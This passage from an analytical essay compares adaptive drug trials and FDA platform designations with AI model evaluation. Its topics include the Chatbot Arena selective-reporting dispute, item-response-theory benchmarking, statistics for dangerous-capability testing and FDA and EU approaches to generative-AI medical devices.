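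The neratinib results also show how adaptive assignment can make totals misleading. Across all subtypes, 37% of neratinib patients had a complete response, compared with 20% of controls. Berry estimates that the rate would have been 27% if the researchers had assigned neratinib equally across subtypes, as they did with the control. Ten of the 17 percentage points between the groups therefore came from giving neratinib to patients who were more likely to respond, and only seven came from the drug, so researchers have to compare patients within each subtype. The same would apply to an AI study that assigned more lawyers to the model that seemed to help lawyers most.

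### Are variants more like drugs or doses?

The FDA asks for a stricter α when a trial tests several doses of one drug, but usually not when it tests different drugs, because comparisons of doses are "closely related questions about the same molecular entity". It takes the same approach to different formulations of a drug and different ways of giving it. If a company tests four doses of a useless drug and needs only one to succeed, dividing α by four, from 2.5% to about 0.6% for each dose, keeps the total risk of a false positive at or below 2.5%.

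AI developers produce several kinds of model variants. Many models now have adjustable reasoning effort, which determines how much computation they use on an answer and is much like a dose. Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, are more like trial formulations, since the developer normally releases one and discards the rest. A small, cheap model and a large, expensive one are more like separate drugs, even if they share training data, because customers will judge each separately.

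Whether a developer should correct for multiple comparisons depends less on how related the models are than on whether a success by any one of them would be enough for the claim it wants to make. If it tests ten checkpoints and will announce that "our new model" beats its rivals as long as one of them does, it has ten chances to make the same claim and should correct for that. If it releases three models and publishes the result for each, it is making three separate claims and doesn't need that correction. Even ten unrelated models would need a correction if the developer published only the highest score.

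### Chatbot Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the closest AI testing has to a working platform trial. Since 2023, its users have entered prompts and voted for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Models enter when developers finish them and leave when the operators retire them. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the platform had by then evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 tests of unreleased ones. On one day in September 2026, the operators added five models to the text leaderboard, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

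Counting each model's wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents, so the operators use a Bradley–Terry model. On the leaderboard's scale, it is

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two models' scores. The operators choose the scores that make all the recorded votes most likely. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%. The formula can include other influences on votes. In May 2026, the operators found that users in one kind of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and they added a term to absorb that advantage.

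Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, note that the scores are reliable only if the sample of comparisons is unbiased, if a model A that beats B would also beat any model C that B beats, and if chains of comparisons link all the models. Retiring models can break those chains. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing without notice to their developers, while the official list of retired models had 47 names.

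The operators also decide how often each model appears, which is a form of adaptive assignment. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, whereas the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. They want the operators to return to a method the operators had themselves proposed, which favours the pairs whose ranking is most uncertain. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators reply that they show the best models more often to give users a better experience. In bandit terms, they gave up some learning to serve current users better, much as Berry did for patients. Weighting the votes can keep the scores unbiased, but scores for rarely shown models will still be less precise.

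### The best of ten

The most serious charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that a few companies privately tested many unreleased variants on the site and could then publish only the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

If ten variants are equally good, their measured scores still differ by chance, and the highest is probably an overestimate. The probability that all ten scores fall less than x standard errors above the true value is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability for one score under a normal distribution. This equals one half at x = 1.5, where Φ(x) is 0.933. The top score is therefore as likely as not to be more than 1.5 standard errors too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high. The average is about 2.0 for 27 variants and about 2.2 for 50.

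To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of ten identical copies would, on average, score about 17 points too high.

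How much this matters in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for twenty. The operators say the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and they put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For evenly matched opponents, the standard error after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or 6 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants would therefore gain about 14 points by chance, so the operators' figure is about right for that case.

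Variants usually differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 11, the highest of ten scores will on average be 35 points above the typical variant's. Under the shrinkage formula from basket trials, 77% of that, or 27 points, comes from real differences and the remaining 8 from luck. In a statement quoted by the news site The Decoder, the operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models to suit people's preferences.

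But a real gain in votes is not necessarily a gain in anything else. The Llama 4 variant that Meta entered was one it had customised to please voters, and the operators said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces. Access to the site's data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more of it, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. (The operators object that the test uses an AI judge and no human votes.)

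Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. It describes the private testing as an unstated policy open to a few favoured companies, while the operators say that they published the rules in March 2024 and that anyone could take part. A passage that Willison (2024) copied from the rules in April 2024 mentions anonymous testing of unreleased models, but not the testing of many variants at once.

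Since September 2025, the operators have marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it includes votes from before release, until enough new votes arrive. This is a good remedy because the new votes are unaffected by the luck that got the variant chosen. Adding 2,000 new votes to 1,000 old ones reduces a bias of 17 points to about 6, and using only the new votes would remove it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires a company that wants a score at an early public launch to confirm in writing that the model is the one it will release. It bars anyone from halting the test of a public model once it has begun.

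Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps three, and for permanent publication of every score. Unless every score is published, readers can't tell whether a leading model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

### Choosing questions adaptively

An evaluator can also adapt the test itself, by choosing each question in light of the model's earlier answers. Some school examinations already work this way. The method relies on item response theory, which applies to single questions the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks. The probability of a correct answer is

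P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the slope, here called discrimination.

Fisher information measures how much a question helps in estimating a model's ability. It equals a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(total information). A question with a = 2 provides 1 unit of information if the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, but only 0.19 if the chance is 95%. To reach a standard error of 0.2, the evaluator would need 25 questions at 50% or about 130 at 95%. The evaluator therefore estimates the model's ability, asks the unused question with the most information at that level, updates the estimate and repeats.

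In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues used the results of 102 models to estimate how difficult each question on six benchmarks was and how well it separated stronger models from weaker ones. They then tested checkpoints from the training runs of six other models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their method ranked models more accurately than a random sample with fifty times as many questions, and the scores fluctuated less from one checkpoint to the next.

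With 50 questions per benchmark, the adaptive method cut the average error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark from 15.2 places to 8.8. Its advantage was smaller over another method of choosing a small set of questions, which used 143. The error fell only from 8.7 places to 8.6, although scores fluctuated less than a third as much. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better ranking to item response theory and the steadier scores to adaptive selection. Steadier scores would help a developer following a training run, but one who wants only a final ranking might do nearly as well with a good fixed set of questions.

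*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks, where more caution is needed. The formula assumes that a model which fails easy questions will almost certainly fail hard ones. If a model is mediocre at chemistry but can correctly describe one dangerous synthesis, the procedure will end up selecting questions of medium difficulty and may never include a question about that synthesis. Adaptive selection is therefore poorly suited to finding exceptions, though it measures general ability well. Like Zhu's predictions, it also needs earlier models' results, which don't exist for a new kind of hazard.

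### Dropping a model that may be dangerous

When researchers dropped a drug from I-SPY 2 for futility, no more patients in the trial received it. When evaluators stop looking for a dangerous capability because early results show little sign of it, the developer becomes more likely to release the model. Stopping early can therefore be reckless in a safety test, even where it would be cautious in a drug trial. A model that succeeds at a hazardous task in one attempt out of ten has a 12% chance of failing twenty attempts in a row, and an evaluator who stopped after those failures would report no successes.

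Evaluators can solve this problem by reversing the hypothesis and assuming that the model's uplift is above the acceptable limit until the data show otherwise. A type I error then means clearing a dangerous model, so the corrections for interim looks protect the public. Without them, five looks would raise the risk of clearing a model that is exactly at the limit from 2.5% to about 7%. Stopping early because a model appears clearly dangerous needs much less protection against error, since a false alarm is the less serious mistake.

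Choosing the variant with the lowest score on a test of hazardous abilities can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose ten variants would each succeed at 20% of hazardous tasks in the long run, and a developer tests each on a different set of 100 tasks and releases the one with the lowest score. The standard error is 4 points, so the chosen variant will score about 14% on average and could pass a 15% limit even though its long-run rate is 20%. The developer should test the chosen variant again on new tasks, as Arena does with new votes. The discarded variants' scores are still evidence about the chosen one, because variants built on the same model probably share much of its knowledge, just as a toxic dose of a drug is a warning about slightly lower doses.

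Adaptive assignment could be more useful here than in ordinary product testing. If researchers assign more participants to the model that seems to help most with a hazardous task, they get the most precise estimate for the model that worries them most. But this also gives more people that help, so researchers have reason to use harmless stand-in tasks and cap the number of participants assigned to that model.

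A developer could ration expensive uplift studies with a rule like I-SPY 2's graduation rule. It would run automated tests on every model and promote a model to a study with people if there is a reasonable chance that the study would find too much uplift. The threshold should be far below I-SPY 2's 85%, perhaps 10%, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than running an unnecessary study. That chance is hard to calculate, however. I-SPY 2's researchers could use the responses of earlier breast cancer patients, but only a handful of uplift studies have measured what people do with models whose automated scores are known.

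## How does the FDA let evidence about one drug technology serve several drugs?

In the trials described so far, researchers share participants, controls or estimates while they are still testing the drugs. The FDA's platform technology designation, which is unrelated to platform trials, can spare a company from repeating some tests of a technology it has already used in an approved drug. Suppose the company has shown that a certain virus can carry a gene into cells, that its factory makes the virus consistently, and that the virus keeps well in a freezer. If its next drug puts a different gene into the same virus, repeating all those tests may teach the FDA very little.

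### The legal tests

Congress created the platform technology designation in December 2022 by adding section 506K to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The U.S. Code's *Platform technologies* section defines a platform technology as a "well-understood and reproducible technology", which can be a molecular structure, a way of delivering a drug, or a vector (a carrier, such as a virus, that brings genetic material into cells). The company has to show that the technology is essential to a drug's structure or function, is adaptable to other drugs with common structural elements, and helps the company develop or make those drugs by a standardised process.

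A technology that fits this definition also has to pass three tests before the FDA can designate it:

1. A drug that the FDA has already approved contains or uses the technology.
2. Preliminary evidence shows that more than one drug could use it "without an adverse effect on quality, manufacturing, or safety".
3. Using it is reasonably likely to bring significant efficiencies, both to developing or making drugs and to the FDA's review of them.

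Because of the first test, the designation can't help a company with the first drug it builds on a new technology. The third test can exclude technologies that reviewers already take for granted. The FDA's guidance for companies, *Platform Technology Designation Program for Drug Development* (2024), lists tablet coating and syringes among the technologies that may not qualify.

A company can apply for a designation when it asks the FDA for permission to test the new drug in people, or at any time afterwards. The FDA has 90 calendar days to decide, and if it refuses, it must explain why in writing. It can also revoke a designation if the technology no longer passes the three tests, again with written reasons.

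Congress gave the FDA a year to issue draft guidance, and the agency published it in May 2024, about five months late. In late August 2026, the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft, so companies had only provisional advice on how the agency would apply the law.

### What a company can reuse

After a designation, the company can rely on data from its earlier application when it applies for approval of a later drug that uses the same technology. Another company can use that data only if the first company grants it a right of reference, usually through a business deal.

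The FDA's examples of reusable evidence are fairly modest. Data on how earlier batches aged can help a company set the shelf life of a similar product. Some safety data from laboratory and animal studies can make a particular test of the new drug unnecessary. The FDA can also consider its earlier inspection findings at the factory, and it may meet the company earlier and more often. If the company later changes the technology in several approved drugs, it can submit the change for all of them together, with an explanation of why the updated technology still qualifies.

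Section 506K explicitly leaves the FDA's standards of evidence for approval unchanged, so the company still has to show that the new drug is safe and effective for its own intended use. The law refers broadly to "data and information" and doesn't exclude results from patients, but the guidance's examples concern manufacturing, stability and nonclinical safety. None involves reusing proof that one drug works as proof that another does. The new drug doesn't automatically get priority review, and the FDA's deadline for reviewing it stays the same.

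The designation also adds less to earlier practice than its name suggests. The FDA points out that companies could already reuse their own data without it if they had a good scientific reason. Under Section 506K, the agency "shall" allow this, but it still decides whether the old data are relevant to the new drug. The main practical gain is probably that a company learns earlier which tests it can skip.

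### Why the drugs have to be so similar

Under the guidance, the new drug should have only "minimal differences" from the approved one in anything that could affect quality or safety, including structure, biological effect and manufacturing. One of the guidance's main examples is lipid nanoparticles, tiny particles of fatty molecules that protect messenger RNA (mRNA) and carry it into cells, which then make a protein by following the mRNA's instructions. A company can change the protein by changing the mRNA sequence and leaving the particle alone, so it seems natural to reuse the evidence about the particle.

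That works only if changing the mRNA sequence doesn't affect the manufacturing process. According to the guidance, the steps that make the mRNA and form the particles should give consistent results whatever the sequence, and the sequence should not affect the product's quality. The type and amount of lipids also matter.

Length is a simple example of a difference that could spoil the comparison. An mRNA molecule is a chain, and one break can make it useless. If each link has the same small probability q of breaking during storage, the share of molecules with n links that stay intact is

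intact share = (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose 80% of the mRNA molecules in an approved vaccine stay intact for a year in storage. If a new vaccine uses the same particle but its mRNA is 10% longer, about 78% will stay intact, and the old shelf life is still a reasonable guide. If the mRNA is twice as long, only 64% will (0.8²). A company that needed at least 70% intact would then be selling a substandard vaccine if it reused the old shelf life. These figures assume that mRNA is equally likely to break anywhere along its length, which is only approximately true. The FDA's examples of good evidence include "similarly sized nucleic acid sequences".

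For particles that carry shorter strands of genetic material, the guidance calls for companies to show that changing the sequence makes no difference within a narrow range of lengths. They should still provide stability data on the specific product, and they should generally manufacture at the same site because small unplanned differences between factories could affect how the drug performs.

An animal study of the particle's lipids may apply to the next vaccine, but the new protein could cause harm of its own. The company therefore has to work out how the differences between the two products might cause a failure, and show that nothing else in the new product interferes with the shared technology.

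A company should also report on all its products that use the technology, including those still in development. This is a sensible protection against selective reporting, which is also a problem on AI leaderboards. Otherwise, a company with one approved drug and three abandoned ones could present the approved drug as typical.

### Sarepta's designation and its revocation

AABB's *FDA Grants First Platform Technology Designation to Sarepta’s Viral Vector* (2025) reports that the first designation went to Sarepta Therapeutics for AAVrh74, a viral vector that carries genes into muscle. Sarepta uses the vector to deliver one gene in Elevidys, its approved drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and a different gene in SRP-9003, the new drug, for a type of limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. In Sarepta's *U.S. FDA Grants Platform Technology Designation to the Viral Vector* (4 June 2025), the company's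 chief scientist said the decision underscored how consistent the vector's data had been "in multiple clinical programs".

The FDA revoked the designation on 18 July, 44 days after that announcement. Three people who had received Elevidys or an experimental treatment with the same vector had died, apparently of acute liver failure, one of them in a limb-girdle trial. The FDA halted the limb-girdle trials and asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, but the company refused that day. The agency explained the revocation in the terms of the second legal test, saying that, given the new safety information, the evidence no longer showed that several drugs could use the vector without an adverse effect on safety.

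In its *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025), Sarepta objected to news reports that linked the death in the limb-girdle trial to Elevidys. The patient had received SRP-9004, which was for a different disease and had a different dose and manufacturing process. Sarepta added that almost 1,000 patients had received Elevidys and that there was no new safety information about patients who could still walk.

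These are good reasons for caution in using the SRP-9004 death to judge Elevidys, since either the dose or the manufacturing process could affect the risk. But they also weaken the case for sharing favourable evidence, because differences large enough to discount a death in one programme are large enough to discount its good results too. Sarepta's two statements do not strictly conflict, because the designation concerned SRP-9003, but the company had cited several programmes together when their results were good. Under the second test, the FDA needed only to find that the evidence of safety across drugs was no longer sufficient. It did not have to prove that the vector caused the deaths.

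Pooling safety data across drugs can be very useful because fatal reactions are often too rare for small trials to detect. If a vector killed one patient in 500, the chance of at least one death would be only 4% in a trial of 20 patients, but 86% among 1,000 patients pooled from several trials. A company that uses the same vector in several drugs should therefore expect a safety problem found with one drug to count against the others.

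BioCentury's *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway’s future is uncertain* (2025) argued that the revocation validated earlier concerns about granting the designation, and questioned whether the scheme had any suitable use yet. The timing is a partial answer to this criticism, because Sarepta told the FDA on 20 June that the SRP-9004 patient's condition was life-threatening, more than two weeks after announcing the designation. The agency therefore couldn't have taken that death into account when it granted the designation. The FDA also attributed the revocation to new information and did not describe the original decision as a mistake.

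The criticism is more persuasive as an objection to the test itself. "Preliminary evidence" of a technology's potential is a low standard for gene therapies, since few people have received most of them. But the low standard is easier to accept because the designation doesn't put a drug on the market. The next drug still needs its own trials, and the FDA was able to withdraw the designation quickly.

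### Krystal's herpes-based vector

About three months later, the FDA granted its second designation to Krystal Biotech's modified herpes simplex virus, which can't reproduce. Krystal Biotech (2025) announced the decision on 14 October. The virus is used in the approved drug Vyjuvek, a gel for the wounds of people with a rare genetic skin disease, and in a new one, KB801, an eye drop for a disease of the cornea, the clear front of the eye.

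Both products use the same virus, but one goes on the skin and the other in the eye. In BioSpace's *Krystal Biotech’s FDA Platform Designation Pushes Limits of the Award*, a Krystal executive said the company and the FDA had not discussed aspects of how the vector is delivered. Sarfaraz Niazi, a pharmacy professor at the University of Illinois, expected the agency to look at differences in tissue exposure, immune response and unintended effects, and said the platform designation "does not pre-clear ocular-specific risks".

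This is a reasonable way to divide the evidence. Krystal can grow and purify the virus the same way wherever a patient applies it, so manufacturing data can carry over from the gel to the eye drop. But years of use on skin can't establish whether the virus irritates an eye, so Krystal is testing KB801 against a placebo in a trial with a planned 60 patients.

In April 2026, the FDA extended the status to two more products, KB407 for cystic fibrosis in the lungs and KB111 for Hailey-Hailey disease, a skin condition (Krystal Biotech, 2026). The agency appears to designate the vector separately for each new product that uses it. This fits the guidance, under which the evidence compares the approved drug with the specific drug in the request.

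Krystal's chief executive describes the result as a "compounding advantage", because each product adds to the data available for the next. That may prove true of manufacturing and laboratory work, where the company expects shorter reviews, but each product still needs largely separate clinical work. Krystal planned new safety studies of five patients for KB407 and about seven for KB111, and larger trials may start in 2027. For Hailey-Hailey disease, it first had to develop a severity scale, because its existing data on the vector could not provide an endpoint. For cystic fibrosis, it still needs a fair comparison and is discussing whether records of untreated patients could supplement a placebo group.

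### Precigen, and a separate route for gene therapies

Precigen (2026) announced a designation for its AdenoVerse technology on 21 September 2026. Its approved drug, Papzimeos, treats recurrent growths in the airways caused by human papillomavirus (HPV). Oncology Pipeline's *After 27 years Precigen gets an approval* describes Papzimeos as a gorilla adenovirus carrying instructions for antigens from HPV types 6 and 11. Antigens are the parts of a virus that the immune system recognises. Precigen's experimental treatment PRGN-2009 uses the same kind of adenovirus with antigens from other HPV types, including type 16.

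In principle, this is close to what the guidance describes, with a common carrier and a limited change to what it carries. But a treatment's success in clearing growths from the airways doesn't prove that a related treatment will shrink a tumour, even if both prompt an immune response to HPV. Insider Monkey's *Precigen (PGEN) Gets FDA Recognition*, an article on an investors' site, notes that the company's cancer programme still needs clinical evidence and that nobody has quantified the savings.

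None of the three companies has yet shown that the designation led to an earlier approval. Sarepta lost the designation within weeks, Precigen received it recently, and Krystal's designated products were still in or awaiting their main trials in May 2026. The argument that the scheme saves time is therefore based on the expectations of companies and the FDA.

*FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) reports on a related new FDA approval framework, for therapies that benefit different subsets of patients with the same disease. Keeping to one disease avoids some of the difficulties Krystal faces, because different versions of a therapy may share an endpoint and a standard of care as well as a vector.

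## Could evidence about one model serve the products and later models built on it?

A software company that builds a medical chatbot on GPT-6 Astra is in a similar position to Krystal when it moved its virus from a skin gel to an eye drop. A lot of testing already exists for the shared component, and repeating all of it seems wasteful. The chatbot puts the same model weights to a new use. OpenAI faces a related question about reusing test results when it replaces GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which has different weights but much the same uses.

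The platform technology designation covers only drugs and biological products, so neither company could apply for one. But Congress and the FDA had to decide when old evidence is good enough for a new product, and their conditions are a useful test for both kinds of reuse.

### The designation's conditions, applied to a model

Under section 506K, a platform technology has to be "well-understood and reproducible". A developer can reproduce a model's weights exactly, which a factory growing viruses can't do with its product. But a company that uses the model over the internet has to trust the developer to keep serving the same copy.

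The "well understood" requirement is much harder to meet. A vaccine maker can estimate how a longer mRNA molecule will affect shelf life, but nobody can inspect a model's weights and estimate how often a product built on it will misstate a dose. Developers can predict average benchmark scores fairly well, but the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on two coding benchmarks shows that an average may be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. Developers do understand some narrower properties, such as the longest document a model accepts, well enough to reuse the evidence.

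The first of the three eligibility tests requires an approved product that already uses the technology. Most AI products need no approval, so there is usually no approved product to start from. Medicine has recently become an exception. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a blog post from a consultancy that builds medical software, reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from a company called UpDoc, with a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise. Innolitics describes the device as having a conversational interface but following a fixed protocol internally, so its clearance is weak evidence about how the same model would behave in a product without one.

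The second test requires preliminary evidence that several products could use the technology without harming quality, manufacturing or safety. Thousands of products already use the same few models, but the absence of harm can't be established for a model in general, since its errors may be harmless in a recipe app and fatal in a dosing tool. The third test requires significant efficiencies, which a general-purpose model easily meets because many companies would otherwise test the same weights separately.

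The FDA's guidance adds that the new product should have only "minimal differences" from the approved one. Two AI products can have the same weights but different instructions, search different documents and serve different users. If a customer fine-tunes the model, the weights change too.

| Condition | From a model to a product | From a model to its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | Only for narrow properties | Only for narrow properties |
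| Reproducible | Yes, if the version is fixed | No, the weights are new |
| Already in an approved product | Rarely | Rarely, and only the old model would be |
| Several products can use it safely | Many use it, but safety depends on the product | The old model's record may not apply |
| Significant efficiencies | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal differences | Doubtful when the users or task change | No agreed way to measure the difference |

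### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has begun to consider the first kind of reuse for medical devices. On 18 August 2026, its device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public to answer by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

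Binding rules may be a long way off. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual devices.

The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the product acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Independence has four steps: the product gives information without directing anyone, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. According to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the harm scale, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high, although both are only information.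 Among products that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The boundaries between the steps are blurred. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with instructions.

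These axes describe products, and one model can appear almost anywhere on them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm, which device makers already assess. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong answer to 2% of questions. If it advises doctors who catch 90% of those errors, 2 answers in every 1,000 lead to a wrong action, compared with 16 if it advises patients who catch 20%. Evidence about the model could establish the 2% error rate, provided the questions are similar, but only evidence about the product can establish how many errors people catch.

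The FDA therefore wants to evaluate the final product that people will use, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on. The agency is considering an exam-like assessment inspired by how doctors qualify, followed by a check under realistic clinical conditions. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require, or how the combinations relate to the three existing risk classes for devices.

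### Master files for foundation models

A company building on someone else's model may know little about how the developer trained or tested it. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary master file, in which the developer would give the agency confidential information about the model. With the developer's permission, device companies could refer to the file in their own applications. The agency already uses such files for drug ingredients and device components. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, who compares the idea to a gel capsule maker keeping its recipe secret from drug companies but showing it to the FDA.

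According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, and its results on healthcare benchmarks for different groups of patients. It could also include a promise to announce updates. The FDA could then review this material once, even if 20 companies built devices on the model.

A master file has a much weaker effect than a platform designation. The FDA grants a designation after finding that a technology meets the legal criteria. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that submitting a master file, by contrast, would not authorise the model for any use. Each device company would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective. This suits a poorly understood technology, because the FDA can learn from the file without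 endorsing the model.

The secrecy can keep device companies from learning about a model's weaknesses, though. A capsule maker's customer usually doesn't need the recipe, since it can test how the finished capsule dissolves. But a device company may never think to test a model on, say, elderly patients' medication lists if it doesn't know the model often fails with them. The FDA's reviewers might see the weakness in the file, but only after the company had designed its product. Developers could avoid much of this problem by giving device companies the list of known failures and keeping only the architecture and training data confidential.

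The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests that a file could attract customers who need FDA authorisation. That may be enough incentive for a developer competing for hospital business, but medicine is a small part of the market for a general-purpose model. A file that records failures could also hurt the developer in a lawsuit.

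### Changes that nobody can describe in advance

The FDA already lets device companies get some updates authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This works well for updates such as retraining an image reader on more scans from the same type of machine.

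It works less well for a product built on a general-purpose model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that some changes come from the model's developer rather than the device company. The device company can't describe an update that another firm has not yet designed, and it may not know when one happens. The FDA asks how companies should detect such updates, which changes they could simply document, and which would need authorisation first. Contracts that require notice would help, as would a right to stay on a fixed version.

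Another approach is to specify the test in advance instead of the change. The FDA suggests that a company could use results from before authorisation as a baseline and test the updated product on the same capabilities. The company should compare every update with that original baseline, because small losses can build up unnoticed if each version is compared only with the one before. Small gains in uplift can build up in the same way. If each update may score up to two points lower than the last, ten updates could lower the score by 20 points without failing any check.

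The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a product in one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The change would save the consultancy's clients money, but the argument is somewhat persuasive for products that change often. Lenz is more sceptical that it will happen, because the FDA said something similar in earlier guidance and has been reluctant to act on it.

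Monitoring catches frequent errors quickly but is slow to find rare ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and clinicians review a random 100 answers each month. Even if they recognised every dangerous answer they saw, they would need about seven months to have an even chance of seeing one, and the chatbot would have given about 350 dangerous answers by then.

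### What people told the FDA

RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that people and organisations sent the FDA more than 500 comments with competing advice. They included patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the idea of the risk axes but raises the most detailed objections to them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it says companies and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage companies to design devices around those lines instead of around the risk. It does not want the axes to decide a device's legal class or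 its route to market.

The Chamber also opposes broad claims of "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks in a product's intended use, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Its members include foundation-model developers, who would have less to prove under that approach. But the approach also best fits the FDA's rule that companies must test the finished device. A general mark for medical competence would tempt companies to treat evidence about one task as evidence about all of them.

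Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is persuasive when one company makes both the model and the device. When different companies make them, the device company knows the patients and the model developer knows the model, so holding only one responsible would make it answer for things it can't see.

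Lenz raises a problem that comes before all of these, which is that the FDA does not discuss how to list what a product must do when its outputs vary. A device company normally derives its pass mark from such a list. Without one, a company reusing evidence about a model cannot decide which evidence is relevant.

### Information for builders in Europe

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and help them meet their own legal duties. Providers can still protect trade secrets, and the duty does not apply to free, open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

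An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluations, but that documentation is for regulators.

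A European company can therefore learn enough to connect a model to its product and rule out obviously unsuitable uses, but it may not get the evidence needed to skip a test. The FDA's master files could contain that evidence, but submitting them would be voluntary and they might be visible only to the agency. A scheme to let builders reuse evidence would need to combine Europe's duty to disclose with the FDA's longer list of contents.

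### One use at a time in Utah

A company can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing one narrow use and collecting evidence on that. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

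On the FDA's axes, the system moves from acting under supervision towards acting alone, but the short list of treatments keeps the possible harm fairly low. Unlike a general-purpose model, the system in the pilot has a defined group of patients, those with acne, and can do only what the list allows.

The stages provide limited assurance. If one prescription in 200 were seriously wrong, there would still be a 61% chance of no such error among the first 100 patients. That chance would fall to 8% among 500 patients, so the second stage is much more informative, as long as the reviewing physician notices every error. A review of the decision might not reveal a reaction that appears weeks later.

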